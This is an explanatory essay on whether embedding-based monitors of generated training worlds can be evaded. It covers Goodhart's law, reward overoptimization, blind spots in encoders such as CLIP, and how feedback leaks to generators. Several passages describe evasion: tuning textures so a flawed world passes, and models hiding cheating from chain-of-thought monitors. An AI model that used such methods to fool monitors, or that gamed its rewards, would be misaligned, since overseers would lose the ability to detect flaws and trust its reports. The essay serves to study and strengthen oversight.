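# Can embedding-based monitors of generated worlds be evaded under optimization pressure?

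## How embeddings are used to monitor generated worlds

AI agents, programs that take a series of actions to reach a goal, increasingly train in simulated worlds that another model has generated. Suppose a model generates two houses where a household robot will practise fetching things. The rooms, furniture and lighting are the same, and a camera carried along the same route records the same frames in both. But in one house, the robot can walk through the wall between the kitchen and the hallway, so it can learn to take shortcuts through walls.

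An embedding-based monitor is an automatic check on such worlds. A trained network, the encoder, turns a recording of each house into a list of numbers, its embedding, and similar recordings should get nearby embeddings. The monitor passes a house if its embedding is close to those of houses people have already reviewed. Both houses in the example would pass. One bad wall may be an accident, but a generator tuned to make worlds that agents learn from, or the agents themselves, could drift toward worlds that have typical embeddings but contain flaws like that wall.

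### What generates the worlds

The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) divides world generators by where the world's rules are kept. Symbolic synthesis produces explicit rules, usually program code, while neural synthesis leaves the rules inside a network that computes what happens next.

A program-written 3D scene belongs to the symbolic family. The generator writes code or a scene file, and a game engine draws the result and handles the physics. Engines commonly store a wall's visible surface separately from the invisible shape that stops bodies from passing through it. A generator that writes the surface but omits the shape produces the faulty house.

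A learned simulator such as Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* starts from a text description or an image and generates the world as the user moves through it. It has no stored wall to inspect, so whether a wall stops anyone depends on what the network generates next. Google DeepMind says one possible use is creating worlds in which agents can learn new skills. It also says continuous interaction is currently limited to about a minute, during which visual details can drift and objects may not persist.

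Other worlds consist only of text. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu et al., 2026) used the language model GPT-5 to generate 1,000 of these, imitating shopping sites, travel services, financial software and the like. Each has a database, about 35 tools that the agent can call, and code that helps check whether the agent completed its task.

Figures from the same paper illustrate why people cannot review all this. Generation cost about $57 per hundred samples. The environments average 1,985 lines of code each, or roughly two million lines in total, which would take a reviewer reading 500 lines an hour about two working years. Training then launched 1,024 copies of environments per step for up to 96 steps, or close to 100,000 runs for a single model. Even careful inspection misses some defects. In *WorldAuditBench* (2026), a test in which auditors move through 3D worlds looking for planted defects,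 people succeeded 83.4% of the time.

### From a rollout to an embedding

The monitor's operator starts by collecting rollouts. A rollout is the recorded sequence of observations and actions from one run of an agent in a world. Something has to choose the actions, and that choice already limits what the recording can contain. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, define a behavioural distance between two environments $E$ and $E'$ that makes the limit precise:

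$$d_{\text{beh}}(E,E';H,\Pi)=\sup_{\pi\in\Pi} D\big(P(z_{1:H}\mid\pi,E),\,P(z_{1:H}\mid\pi,E')\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and $\Pi$ is the set of policies available for probing. $z_{1:H}$ is everything observable over $H$ steps, namely the agent's observations, actions and feedback. $D$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Each policy is run in both environments, and the gap is the largest distance between the two resulting distributions of $z_{1:H}$ for any policy in $\Pi$.

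For the two houses, the distance is zero if every policy in $\Pi$ uses the doors, but adding one policy that bumps into walls makes the distance large. A difference between worlds is consequential if it changes what an agent can do or learns to do in them. A monitor given only a few well-behaved rollouts can miss such a difference, whatever encoder it uses, because the rollouts may not contain it.

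Next, an encoder converts the frames into embeddings. A common choice for images is CLIP, a family of encoders that OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, whose outputs lie in the same space. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Each training step compares every image with every caption in a batch of 32,768 image–caption pairs, then adjusts both networks to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the mismatched ones.

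CLIP's training teaches its image encoder to represent whatever helps match pictures with their captions. People often mention kitchens in captions but seldom mention whether someone could walk through the kitchen wall, so there is little reason to expect CLIP to represent that, though this is inferred from the training method, not measured. For text environments, a text encoder embeds a description of the environment or its code.

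A rollout of 600 frames now yields 600 embeddings, and most comparisons need one per world. The simplest way to pool them is to take the average:

$$\bar z=\frac{1}{600}\sum_{t=1}^{600} z_t$$

If a defect is visible in 6 of the 600 frames and shifts the embedding of each of those frames by the same amount $\delta$, the average embedding shifts by $6\delta/600$, or 1% of $\delta$. Ordinary variation between kitchens can easily exceed that.

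Averaging also discards the order of the frames. When the robot passes through the wall from the kitchen into the hallway, almost every frame it records could also be recorded in the sound house. The sequence is impossible, but the average is the same whatever the order.

The operator could skip the pooling and check every frame, which avoids diluting brief defects but raises the number of false alarms. If a threshold wrongly flags one ordinary frame in a thousand, and errors in different frames are independent, about 45% of defect-free 600-frame rollouts will contain at least one flagged frame. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring frames resemble each other, but the operator still has to account for rollout length when setting the threshold.

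### Comparing worlds with a reference set

The reference set consists of the reviewed worlds whose embeddings define what the monitor counts as typical. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The nearest-neighbor distance of a new world $x$ is its distance to the closest member of the reference set $R$, for instance $\min_{r\in R}\,(1-\cos(x,r))$. An outlier monitor flags worlds for which this distance is large. The operator can also cluster the embeddings and have a person inspect a few worlds from each cluster. That saves labour, but it relies on the worlds in a cluster being alike in the ways that matter, and the two houses would land in the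 same cluster.

Some problems only show up in a whole collection. A generator might produce a thousand houses, each unremarkable, that all have the same floor plan. The standard score for comparing collections is the Fréchet distance. It summarizes each set of embeddings by its mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ (the spread of the embeddings in every direction), and, as Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, set it out, computes

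$$\text{FD}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2\big(\Sigma_r^{1/2}\,\Sigma_g\,\Sigma_r^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big)$$

where $r$ marks the reference set, $g$ the generated set, and $\operatorname{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The first term grows when the generated worlds differ from the reference on average. The second grows when they are more varied, less varied, or varied in other directions. With the image encoder InceptionV3 the result is the well-known FID score, and with the video encoder I3D it is FVD; researchers also compute it with CLIP.

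Any two sets of embeddings with the same mean and covariance have a Fréchet distance of zero, even if they differ in other ways. Rare defects also have little effect on the distance. For example, suppose the reference embeddings have a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and a defect shifts a world's embedding by 1 in that direction. If every generated world has the defect, the distance is 1. If one world in a hundred has it, the distance is about 0.00012.

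A high score is also hard to act on, because it shows that two sets differ but not how. Lee and Kim broke the score down by direction for images from the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, using photographs from the COCO dataset as the reference. One of the 2,048 directions accounted for 24% of the score, and it mostly ran from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of a single subject. An operator who saw only the total score could not tell whether the generator was broken or was just producing simpler pictures.

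### Embedding filters already in use

Environment developers have used embedding-based tools since at least 2025, mainly to remove duplicates and measure variety. Most of the filters were not designed to check for defects.

*SynthTools* (2025) removes near-copies among generated tools using a graph built from the cosine similarity of their names and descriptions. Wang and colleagues drop scenarios whose cosine similarity to an existing one reaches 0.85. A survey by Li and colleagues describes several more systems. EnvScaler, which writes tool environments as code, uses embedding similarity and a two-dimensional map of the embeddings to examine how widely its topics spread. V-GameGym clusters code from large repositories to choose varied starting points for games. Genie Envisioner, a video simulator for robots, comes closest to monitoring the worlds themselves. It generates several videos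 from one instruction and scores their diversity by the pairwise similarity of their CLIP embeddings.

*NexForge* (2026) describes a pipeline that rejects a new scenario if it is too close to an accepted one, again with a cosine threshold of 0.85. Among 5,600 accepted scenarios, the closest pair has a similarity of 0.837. A typical scenario has a similarity of 0.62 to 0.68 to its nearest neighbor, depending on the method that generated it, while random pairs average around 0.3. The absence of near-duplicates is weak evidence of variety, however, because the audit used the same embedding model as the filter, so scenarios that passed the filter were very unlikely to fail the audit. A novelty filter also does the opposite of an outlier monitor, since it rejects scenarios that are too close to accepted ones and lets distant ones through.

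Embeddings are also used to score whole sets of environments. In *SPADE* (2026), one model designs environments while another learns to solve them. *SPADE* measures variety in batches of 24 environments with the Vendi score, which uses pairwise similarities to estimate how many effectively different items a set contains, and divides that score by the number of items. When the designer had no training or memory but could still draw on a corpus of source text, the result was 0.70, equivalent to about 17 distinct environments out of 24. Without the corpus, it fell to 0.04, or about one distinct environment. An embedding-based monitor should easily catch a collapse of that size.

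Embedding diversity can miss bugs in generated environments. Wang and colleagues found that the embedding diversity of their collection stayed stable as it grew, and took this as a sign that new environments kept adding new content. They also had two language models check 100 of the environments for bugs. One found bugs in 74% of them and the other in 83%, though many of the bugs affected only a few tools or unusual inputs, and environment errors interrupted only about 4% of training runs. When the researchers replaced GPT-5 as the generator with Qwen3.5, a weaker open model, the share of buggy environments rose from 83% to 100% and the average number of bugs in each rose from 2.7 to 3.8. The average distance between embeddings barely changed, from 0.34 to 0.35, so that measure alone would have given no reason to prefer one generator over the other.

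This is partly because these embeddings were computed from scenario descriptions, database layouts and lists of tools, not from rollouts. A refund tool's description is the same whether or not the refund goes through. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) argues more broadly that such methods mostly measure surface diversity, which may not reflect the abilities a model acquires in training.

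### Three ways past the monitor

A blind spot is a difference that matters but barely changes the monitor's score, such as the missing wall. Evasion here means that content the monitor was meant to flag gets past it, whether or not anything was aiming for that. Evasion can happen in three ways, which call for different precautions.

Deliberate evasion requires a person or model that has information about the monitor and tries to defeat it. A contributor to a shared pool of worlds might hide a flaw in a house and then adjust the textures until the embedding looks ordinary.

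An optimizer can find the same blind spot even if no one intends to evade the monitor. Developers might reward a generator for worlds that pass the monitor, or regenerate each rejected world until a version passes. Both are forms of optimization pressure, meaning any process that favors some outputs by a score. Fixing a flaw raises the pass rate, but so does moving it to where the encoder does not capture it, and the process favors whichever change is easier to reach.

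Incidental drift can occur without anyone seeing or using the monitor's score. Developers might reward a generator for learnability, a measure of how much an agent can gain from a world, and worlds with slightly broken physics might happen to score well on it. If those worlds also look normal, the collection shifts toward worlds the monitor misses, without anyone intending it. Keeping the monitor's score secret would hinder a saboteur but would not prevent this drift.

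No published experiment appears to have trained a world generator under such pressure and then measured what an embedding-based monitor missed. The nearest evidence comes from image generators, video metrics, attacks on CLIP and audits of 3D worlds, and applying it to world generators takes an inference each time. That leaves room for four views:

- Any measure under optimization pressure will be gamed sooner or later, and embeddings are no exception.
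- A monitor stays informative as long as its scores never influence the training or selection of worlds.
- The blind spots belong to today's encoders, and stronger ones, especially those that represent motion, can close the gaps.
- No encoder of recordings will be enough, because some differences only come to light when an agent acts in the world and tries the wall.

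## The view that any measure under optimization pressure will be gamed

People who expect an embedding-based monitor to fail usually start from Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high score without achieving what its designers wanted the score to measure.

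An embedding-based monitor scores a generated world by how close it is to worlds people have reviewed, while developers care about whether the world is sound. Among the reviewed worlds, the score may match soundness well. But a process that selects for high scores will favor anything that raises the score, whether or not it makes a world sounder.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can make a proxy (the thing measured) diverge from the goal.

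Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary measurement error. Suppose a generator produces many versions of a house and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Part of that score reflects how sound the house is, and part is luck, such as lighting that happens to match the reference set. In the simplest model the score is $M=G+X$, where $G$ is the true value and $X$ is an independent error, both normally distributed around zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula that in this case reduces to

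$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid M=m]=m\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)+\operatorname{Var}(X)}$$

If value and error have equal variance, the fraction is one half, so a world scoring 4 has an expected value of 2. If the error has three times the variance of the value, the expected value is 1. Every inexact measure has this effect, but it is mild. A world scoring 4 still has a higher expected value than one scoring 3, so a monitor with only this fault would overstate quality but still rank worlds in the right order on average.

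Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection favours worlds outside the range in which anyone checked the measure. Among reviewed houses, steady footage may correlate with sound construction, because glitches make the picture flicker. But the steadiest footage could come from a learned simulator in which nothing moves when the robot pushes it. Every frame would show an ordinary kitchen, but the robot could not practise fetching anything there.

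*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, notes that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart and that optimizing too hard pushes outputs out of the typical range. An outlier monitor rewards only a typical embedding, so it may not protect against extremal Goodhart. A world's embedding can lie in the middle of the reference set even if the world is very unusual in ways the embedding leaves out.

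In causal Goodhart, someone raises the score in a way that bypasses whatever made it informative. Suppose houses built from a well-tested library of parts look typical and also have working collision shapes, the invisible shapes that stop bodies from passing through walls. A generator that copies the library's textures onto its own walls can make houses that look typical but lack working collision shapes. Choosing typical-looking houses from existing ones would have preserved the link between appearance and collision shapes, because most of those houses would still come from the library.

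Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own goals, like the contributor who adjusts a flawed house's textures until the house passes. Paying for each accepted house would encourage this. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to a possibly untrue story in which British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

### Counting the directions an embedding ignores

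A geometric argument is meant to show that every encoder leaves room for evasion. A 224×224 color image consists of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. CLIP ViT-L/14, one version of CLIP's image encoder, turns them into an embedding of 768. For a small change $\delta$ to an image $x$, the encoder $f$ behaves approximately like a linear map:

$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+J\delta$$

The matrix $J$ has 768 rows and 150,528 columns, and its entries give the rate at which each number in the embedding changes with each number in the image. Its rank is at most 768, so at least 149,760 independent directions satisfy $J\delta=0$. To first order, moving the image along any of them leaves the embedding unchanged. Averaging over a rollout of 600 frames adds more such directions, because 90,316,800 numbers are then reduced to the same 768.

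This does not show that any of those directions matters. Many may be faint patterns of static that no change to a house would produce. Doubling the width and height of the image would add about 450,000 directions but no new way for a house to be faulty. If 200 numbers could describe everything that matters about a house, a 768-number embedding could hold them all, and the count of ignored directions would be the same. The count also leaves out some blind spots. A wall without a collision shape can leave every pixel of a rollout unchanged, so no direction in pixel space corresponds to it.

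The argument therefore needs a reason why optimization would end up in the directions that matter. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, propose one, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. It holds that an evaluator compresses many qualities into a simple score, so very different behaviors can receive the same score, and training drifts toward those that achieve it with the least effort. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes a related proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimizing a finite set of measured qualities must put too little effort into the unmeasured ones.

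A world generator might economize on program code. Collision shapes take extra lines to write and may not change the footage, so a generator optimized to produce good-looking houses with little code would drop them first. The size of this effect depends on how much extra code a sound house needs. If the game engine adds collision shapes automatically, the generator saves no code by leaving them out.

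### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as optimization pressure on a proxy grows. They studied text answers from GPT-3 series models, which are now outdated, though later work still builds on the study's curves. The proxies were reward models, networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to produce the "gold" score. They trained the proxies, which had 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgments. They then optimized answers against a proxy and checked the gold score.

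They measured pressure by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the optimized model's distribution of outputs $\pi$ has moved from the original distribution $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one, for a divergence of $\log n-(n-1)/n$. Reinforcement learning instead changes the model's weights to raise the proxy score. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the gold scores $R$ followed two curves:

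$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. In both curves, true quality rises and then falls while the proxy score keeps improving. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at $d=\alpha/\beta$. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), and it then predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$ (about 10 nats). They attribute the decline mostly to extremal Goodhart, since regressional error alone could not make quality fall.

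Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. The size of the model under optimization made little difference, but the experiments covered only two sizes. Later work has done little to clarify the effect of model size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a later result in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimized less than one with 1 billion, but it also cites evidence that more capable agents often exploit badly specified rewards.

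Research has made more progress on the role of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a law for the largest gain in true quality that a proxy can support. It grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Pressure beyond about $\log M$ brings no further gain and risks overoptimization. Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, up to 300,000 comparisons and best-of-$N$ up to 8,192. The predicted dependence on $M$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak quality when the labels contained no noise, though for the smallest proxy a plain $\log M$ fitted almost equally well.

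Because of the logarithm, the achievable gain grows slowly with the number of comparisons. Ignoring constants, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for instance from a thousand to a trillion. Nobody has tested whether reviewed worlds limit a monitor as comparisons limit a reward model. If they do, a reference set ten times larger would allow only slightly more optimization pressure.

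### Penalties for leaving the original model

*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) proves that an image generator trained only to maximize a score, with no restraint on its distribution, would produce only the single highest-scoring image for each prompt. This is because the average score of a collection cannot exceed that of its best member, and repeating that member reaches the limit. A generator rewarded only for typical houses would likewise settle on one house. However, the proof concerns only the loss of variety. If the best-scoring house is sound, so are its copies, and a comparison of whole collections, such as the Fréchet distance, would detect the lost variety.

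The usual restraint is to subtract from the score a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the generator's current and original distributions. Gao and colleagues found that this worked no better than stopping training early. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, find that the penalty can fail completely when the error in the score is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

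Suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, so it exceeds 1,000 in one world out of a billion. A tuned generator raises that share to one in a hundred and leaves the rest as they were. Its average score rises by about 10 or more, at a divergence of only 0.15 nats. It could get the same rise at a divergence of about 0.0003 nats by producing errors above a million in one world out of 100,000. The average score can therefore rise without limit while the divergence penalty approaches zero and almost every world remains as good or bad as before. If the error followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the share of errors above 1,000 to one in a hundred would require a divergence of about 5,000 nats.

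Kwa and colleagues prove that such high-scoring solutions exist, but they don't prove that training would find them. They also prove that relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit if true value has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of true value. In the two open reward models they examined, the scores looked mostly light-tailed.

Bounded scores rule out this failure, and typicality scores are bounded. Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, and a house's distance from the reference set cannot fall below zero. A monitor that rewards closeness should therefore avoid the heavy-tailed catastrophe, but sound and broken houses may still both reach the maximum score.

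Light-tailed error can still be a problem if error and true value depend on each other. Kwa and colleagues use this dependence to explain the declines that Gao and colleagues observed. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The score has an error with a standard deviation of 2 for cases within one standard deviation of average, and is exact for all others. The highest scores then come almost entirely from cases in that range with large positive errors, so selecting harder for score cannot raise the expected value beyond one standard deviation above average. The expected value approaches that limit, rather than the average as Kwa and colleagues claim, because cases at the top of the range need the smallest errors to score highly.

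How bad Goodhart's law gets therefore depends on how the error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when the error is normally distributed. When the error has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, score and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that error and goal are independent. In its normally distributed case, which it calls benign, the goal keeps rising with the score, even though their correlation fades among the highest scores. In another case, where the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the goal is low, selecting for high scores drives the goal to its minimum.

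### Reward hacking as adversarial attack

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) argues that reward hacking in image generators is a form of adversarial attack. An attacker can raise a network's output by computing its gradient, the direction in pixel space that raises the output fastest, and changing the image slightly in that direction. Several methods for tuning image generators use the same gradient to update the generator's weights. The generator can therefore learn to add to its images the same changes an attacker would make afterwards.

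If that is right, hacking should be worst where small changes to an image cause large changes in reward. Kim and Sim measured this sharpness as the drop from an image's reward $r(x)$ to the lowest reward within a small distance $\rho$:

$$S=\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x)-\min_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert<\rho}r(x+\epsilon)\Big]$$

The researchers tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise one preference score and tracked two others during training. Sharpness correlated at −0.80 with one of the tracked scores and −0.67 with the other. Many things change together during training, so these correlations alone do not establish that sharpness is the cause. There is stronger evidence in the fact that hacking decreased when they trained on the lowest reward in the neighborhood or made a similar worst-case change to the generator's weights. Combining the two worked best.

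The argument matters for embedding-based monitors because, as Jena and colleagues note, common reward models for images such as PickScore are fine-tuned versions of CLIP. But the attack needs a gradient that reaches the generator. A learned simulator that outputs frames can receive one from the encoder. When a language model writes a world as code and a game engine draws it, the gradient usually does not pass through the engine, so the generator gets only a score or a verdict. This weakens the comparison with adversarial attacks, though selection can still find blind spots by trial and error.

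### Whether real pressure goes that far

The main objection is that a proxy can be open to gaming in principle and still work under the pressure developers actually apply. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective defined by outcomes causes catastrophe, and that specifying the objective well enough to prevent this would take an impractical amount of information. But under the same conditions, simple or random behavior is safe, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives valuable results. They also observe that most recorded cases of reward hacking have been benign.

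For simple uses of a monitor, we can calculate a limit on the damage from gaming. Suppose 2% of a generator's houses have a defect in the monitor's blind spot, and the developer discards the 10% of houses that fail the check. Even if every defective house passes, their share of accepted houses rises only to 2%/0.9, or 2.2%. This filter applies $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.1 nats, of optimization pressure. Keeping the best-scoring of 16 houses applies 1.8 nats and could raise the share to at most 28%.

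Repeated training weakens these limits. If the developer retrains the generator on accepted houses and filters again, with 90% passing each time, ten rounds could raise the share to 5.7%, and after a hundred rounds the limit no longer rules anything out. Reinforcement learning on the monitor's score can take many more than a hundred steps. Developers can update the proxy during training, and Gao and colleagues calculate that doing so $k$ times would add about $\beta d\log k$ to true quality under reinforcement learning. For a monitor, this might mean reviewing new houses and adding them to the reference set, but that would do little about features its encoder never represents.

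A low KL divergence doesn't prove that optimization pressure is low either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) used reinforcement learning to tune a model for legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while correct answers on a held-out test fell from 42 to 28 out of 84. The logged divergence was still below 0.01 nats. A divergence that small between whole answers could change accuracy by only about six percentage points, so the figure was probably an average per token, which adds up over a long answer. Chance may also explain part of the drop, because the test was small.

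No one has yet fitted such a curve for an embedding-based monitor, so we don't know where true quality would peak. The objection is strong for a filter that rejects a few worlds once, but much weaker for a generator trained on the monitor's score over thousands of steps.

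## The view that a monitor kept out of training stays informative

On this view, the answer to Goodhart's law is to keep the monitor out of training, because a generator can adapt to a monitor's scores only if they affect its training. Suppose a developer trains a house generator on other goals, while an embedding-based monitor checks a sample of its houses and sends the results to a person who changes nothing. The generator gets no extra reward for houses that pass, so the monitor's results don't push it toward faults the monitor misses. If the monitor caught 70% of faulty houses before training, it should still catch about 70% afterward, provided the mix of faults stays the same.

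### Why checking differs from training

A post on the Alignment Forum, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, makes the case with simple arithmetic. It concerns a test for AI systems with goals their developers did not intend, but the same numbers can describe world generators. Suppose one training recipe in ten yields a generator that makes sound houses, and a monitor passes 90% of sound generators and 10% of faulty ones. The developer trains a generator, checks it once at the end and, if it fails, discards it and tries another recipe. A generator that passes is then sound with probability

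$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.1}=0.5$$

Finding one that passes takes five or six attempts on average. The extra attempts do not lower the 50%, because each attempt is independent of earlier verdicts.

If the developer instead changes the training objective to penalize failing the test, the post's estimate is 10%, the same as with no test. The estimate assumes every faulty generator that fails the test is a small adjustment away from a faulty one that passes. Training would then make that adjustment and leave the fault. The post compares two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. One asks strangers to translate a sentence, and the first to manage it probably speaks French. The other puts up a poster with the sentence and the prize, so passers-by look up the translation.

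How strongly a pass suggests that a generator is sound still depends on how many recipes work and how much more often sound generators pass than unsound ones. If 1% of recipes work and sound generators are only twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the chance of soundness to about 2%. A commenter on the post also notes that recipes may succeed or fail together, in which case trying another helps little. Real developers also try recipes similar to those that scored well, rather than drawing them at random, so the scores influence later generators.

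A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that developers have many imperfect measures, some of which are more useful in training and others when kept out of it. Keeping a measure out of training preserves it for checking, but developers give up any improvement that training on it could have brought.

### The advice from AI laboratories

AI laboratories have faced this choice with chains of thought, the written reasoning that many language models produce before they answer. Developers monitor this reasoning to catch cheating, but models penalized for reasoning that a monitor flags can learn to cheat without revealing it there. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) therefore recommends against putting strong optimization pressure directly on chains of thought. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind,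 Anthropic and elsewhere (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) ask developers to consider how their training decisions affect what monitors can read. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, similarly warn that a monitor whose verdicts feed into the reward may start out useful and later stop detecting bad behavior.

Training on a monitor does not always ruin it. OpenAI found that light optimization pressure could make models more capable and better behaved, though it warned that developers would struggle to tell when a model had begun to hide its intent. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used a monitor of a coding model's internal activations to guide reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero even when they doubled the length of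 training.

Applying the laboratories' advice to generated worlds is an inference. A model can write one thing and do another, but footage of a house comes from the house itself. For a plainly visible fault, such as a chair floating in mid-air, the easiest way to stop the alarm may therefore be to put the chair on the floor. The advice applies best where a generator can change how a world looks without changing how it works, for example by altering a wall's texture but not its collision shape.

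### How much information reaches the generator

Optimization pressure can reach a monitor by at least five paths, which differ enormously in bandwidth, the amount of information they carry back. The table gives rough upper limits in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training.

| Path | What it carries back | Rough ceiling |
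|---|---|---|
| Gradients through the encoder | How the score would change with each pixel value | 2.4 million bits per frame |
| A reward term | One score per world | 16 million bits per million worlds |
| Filtering worlds before training | Pass or fail for each world | 1 million bits per million worlds |
| Designers who change the generator until alarms stop | Whether alarms fell, or which worlds set them off | 20 bits for 20 yes-or-no results; about 1,500 bits for a list of 100 flagged worlds in a million |
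| Choice among checkpoints | Which version scored best | 4 bits for 16 checkpoints |

The first two rows assume 16 bits per number, and the frame is the 224×224 image from the earlier example. The checkpoint figure is $\log_2 16$. The filter's total falls below the listed maximum when most worlds pass, because each verdict then carries less information on average. If 90% pass, a million verdicts carry at most about 470,000 bits, and if 99% pass, at most about 81,000.

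Statisticians have studied a similar problem, in which researchers use results from a data set to decide what to try next on the same data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) uses the fact that $k$ bits of earlier results can take at most $2^k$ different values. Suppose that, for any fixed set of answers from the monitor, the chance of ending up with a faulty generator that passes is at most $\beta$. When the answers really come from the monitor, the chance is at most

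$$2^k\beta$$

If $\beta$ is one in a thousand, choosing the best of 16 checkpoints, which is four bits of selection, raises the limit to 16 in a thousand. At ten bits, or the best of 1,024, the limit exceeds 100% and no longer guarantees anything. Filtering and reward terms apply far more selection than that.

But the bound gives the worst case, and most of a filter's million answers may do no harm. The answers shape the generator only if the developer retrains it on the worlds that passed. Otherwise, they affect only which worlds the agents train in.

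Test sets have also held up better under reuse than the theory suggests. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, explains that when designers see each model's test score before building the next, the $k$-th model can draw on at least $k-1$ bits about earlier ones. With $n$ test examples, the possible error then grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$ instead of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. For 1,000 models and 50,000 examples, ignoring constants, that is about 14 percentage points instead of 1.2. Yet *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) observes that researchers have reported hundreds of results on one test set of that size, and probably queried it thousands of times, without the worst case appearing. This is only partly reassuring for world monitors. Overfitting to a test set depends on chance features of a finite sample, which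 a larger sample would reduce, but an encoder that ignores collision shapes will miss them however many houses it processes.

Information can also leak when no score is passed back. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026), three language models repeatedly rewrote programs for graphics chips, and the search kept each version that scored better on a set of measured configurations. One configuration per task was held out of the search. Of 53 final programs that had become faster on the measured configurations, 16 did not carry the gain over to the held-out one. Two of these had reached the limits of the hardware. The other 14 were fitted too closely to the measured configurations, although nobody had asked the models to game anything, and the held-out configuration revealed this when the search's own score could not.

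In three tasks, however, the written instructions accidentally disclosed the held-out configuration, and some models passed by writing special code for it. That code disappeared when Gallego removed the disclosure and reran the tasks. A world designer who knows which encoder the monitor uses could likewise evade the monitor with very few bits of feedback, since the chance $\beta$ of evading it would be high from the start.

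### The dilemma of acting on alarms

A monitor completely separated from training would be useless, because the robot would keep practising in the faulty house even after an alarm. But every response to an alarm is a form of selection. Deleting flagged houses raises the share of remaining faults that the monitor missed. If the developer changes the generator and runs the monitor again, the developer keeps the changes that stop the alarm. Korbak and colleagues suggest returning to an earlier checkpoint when a model's reasoning becomes harder to monitor, but that choice is also guided by a measurement.

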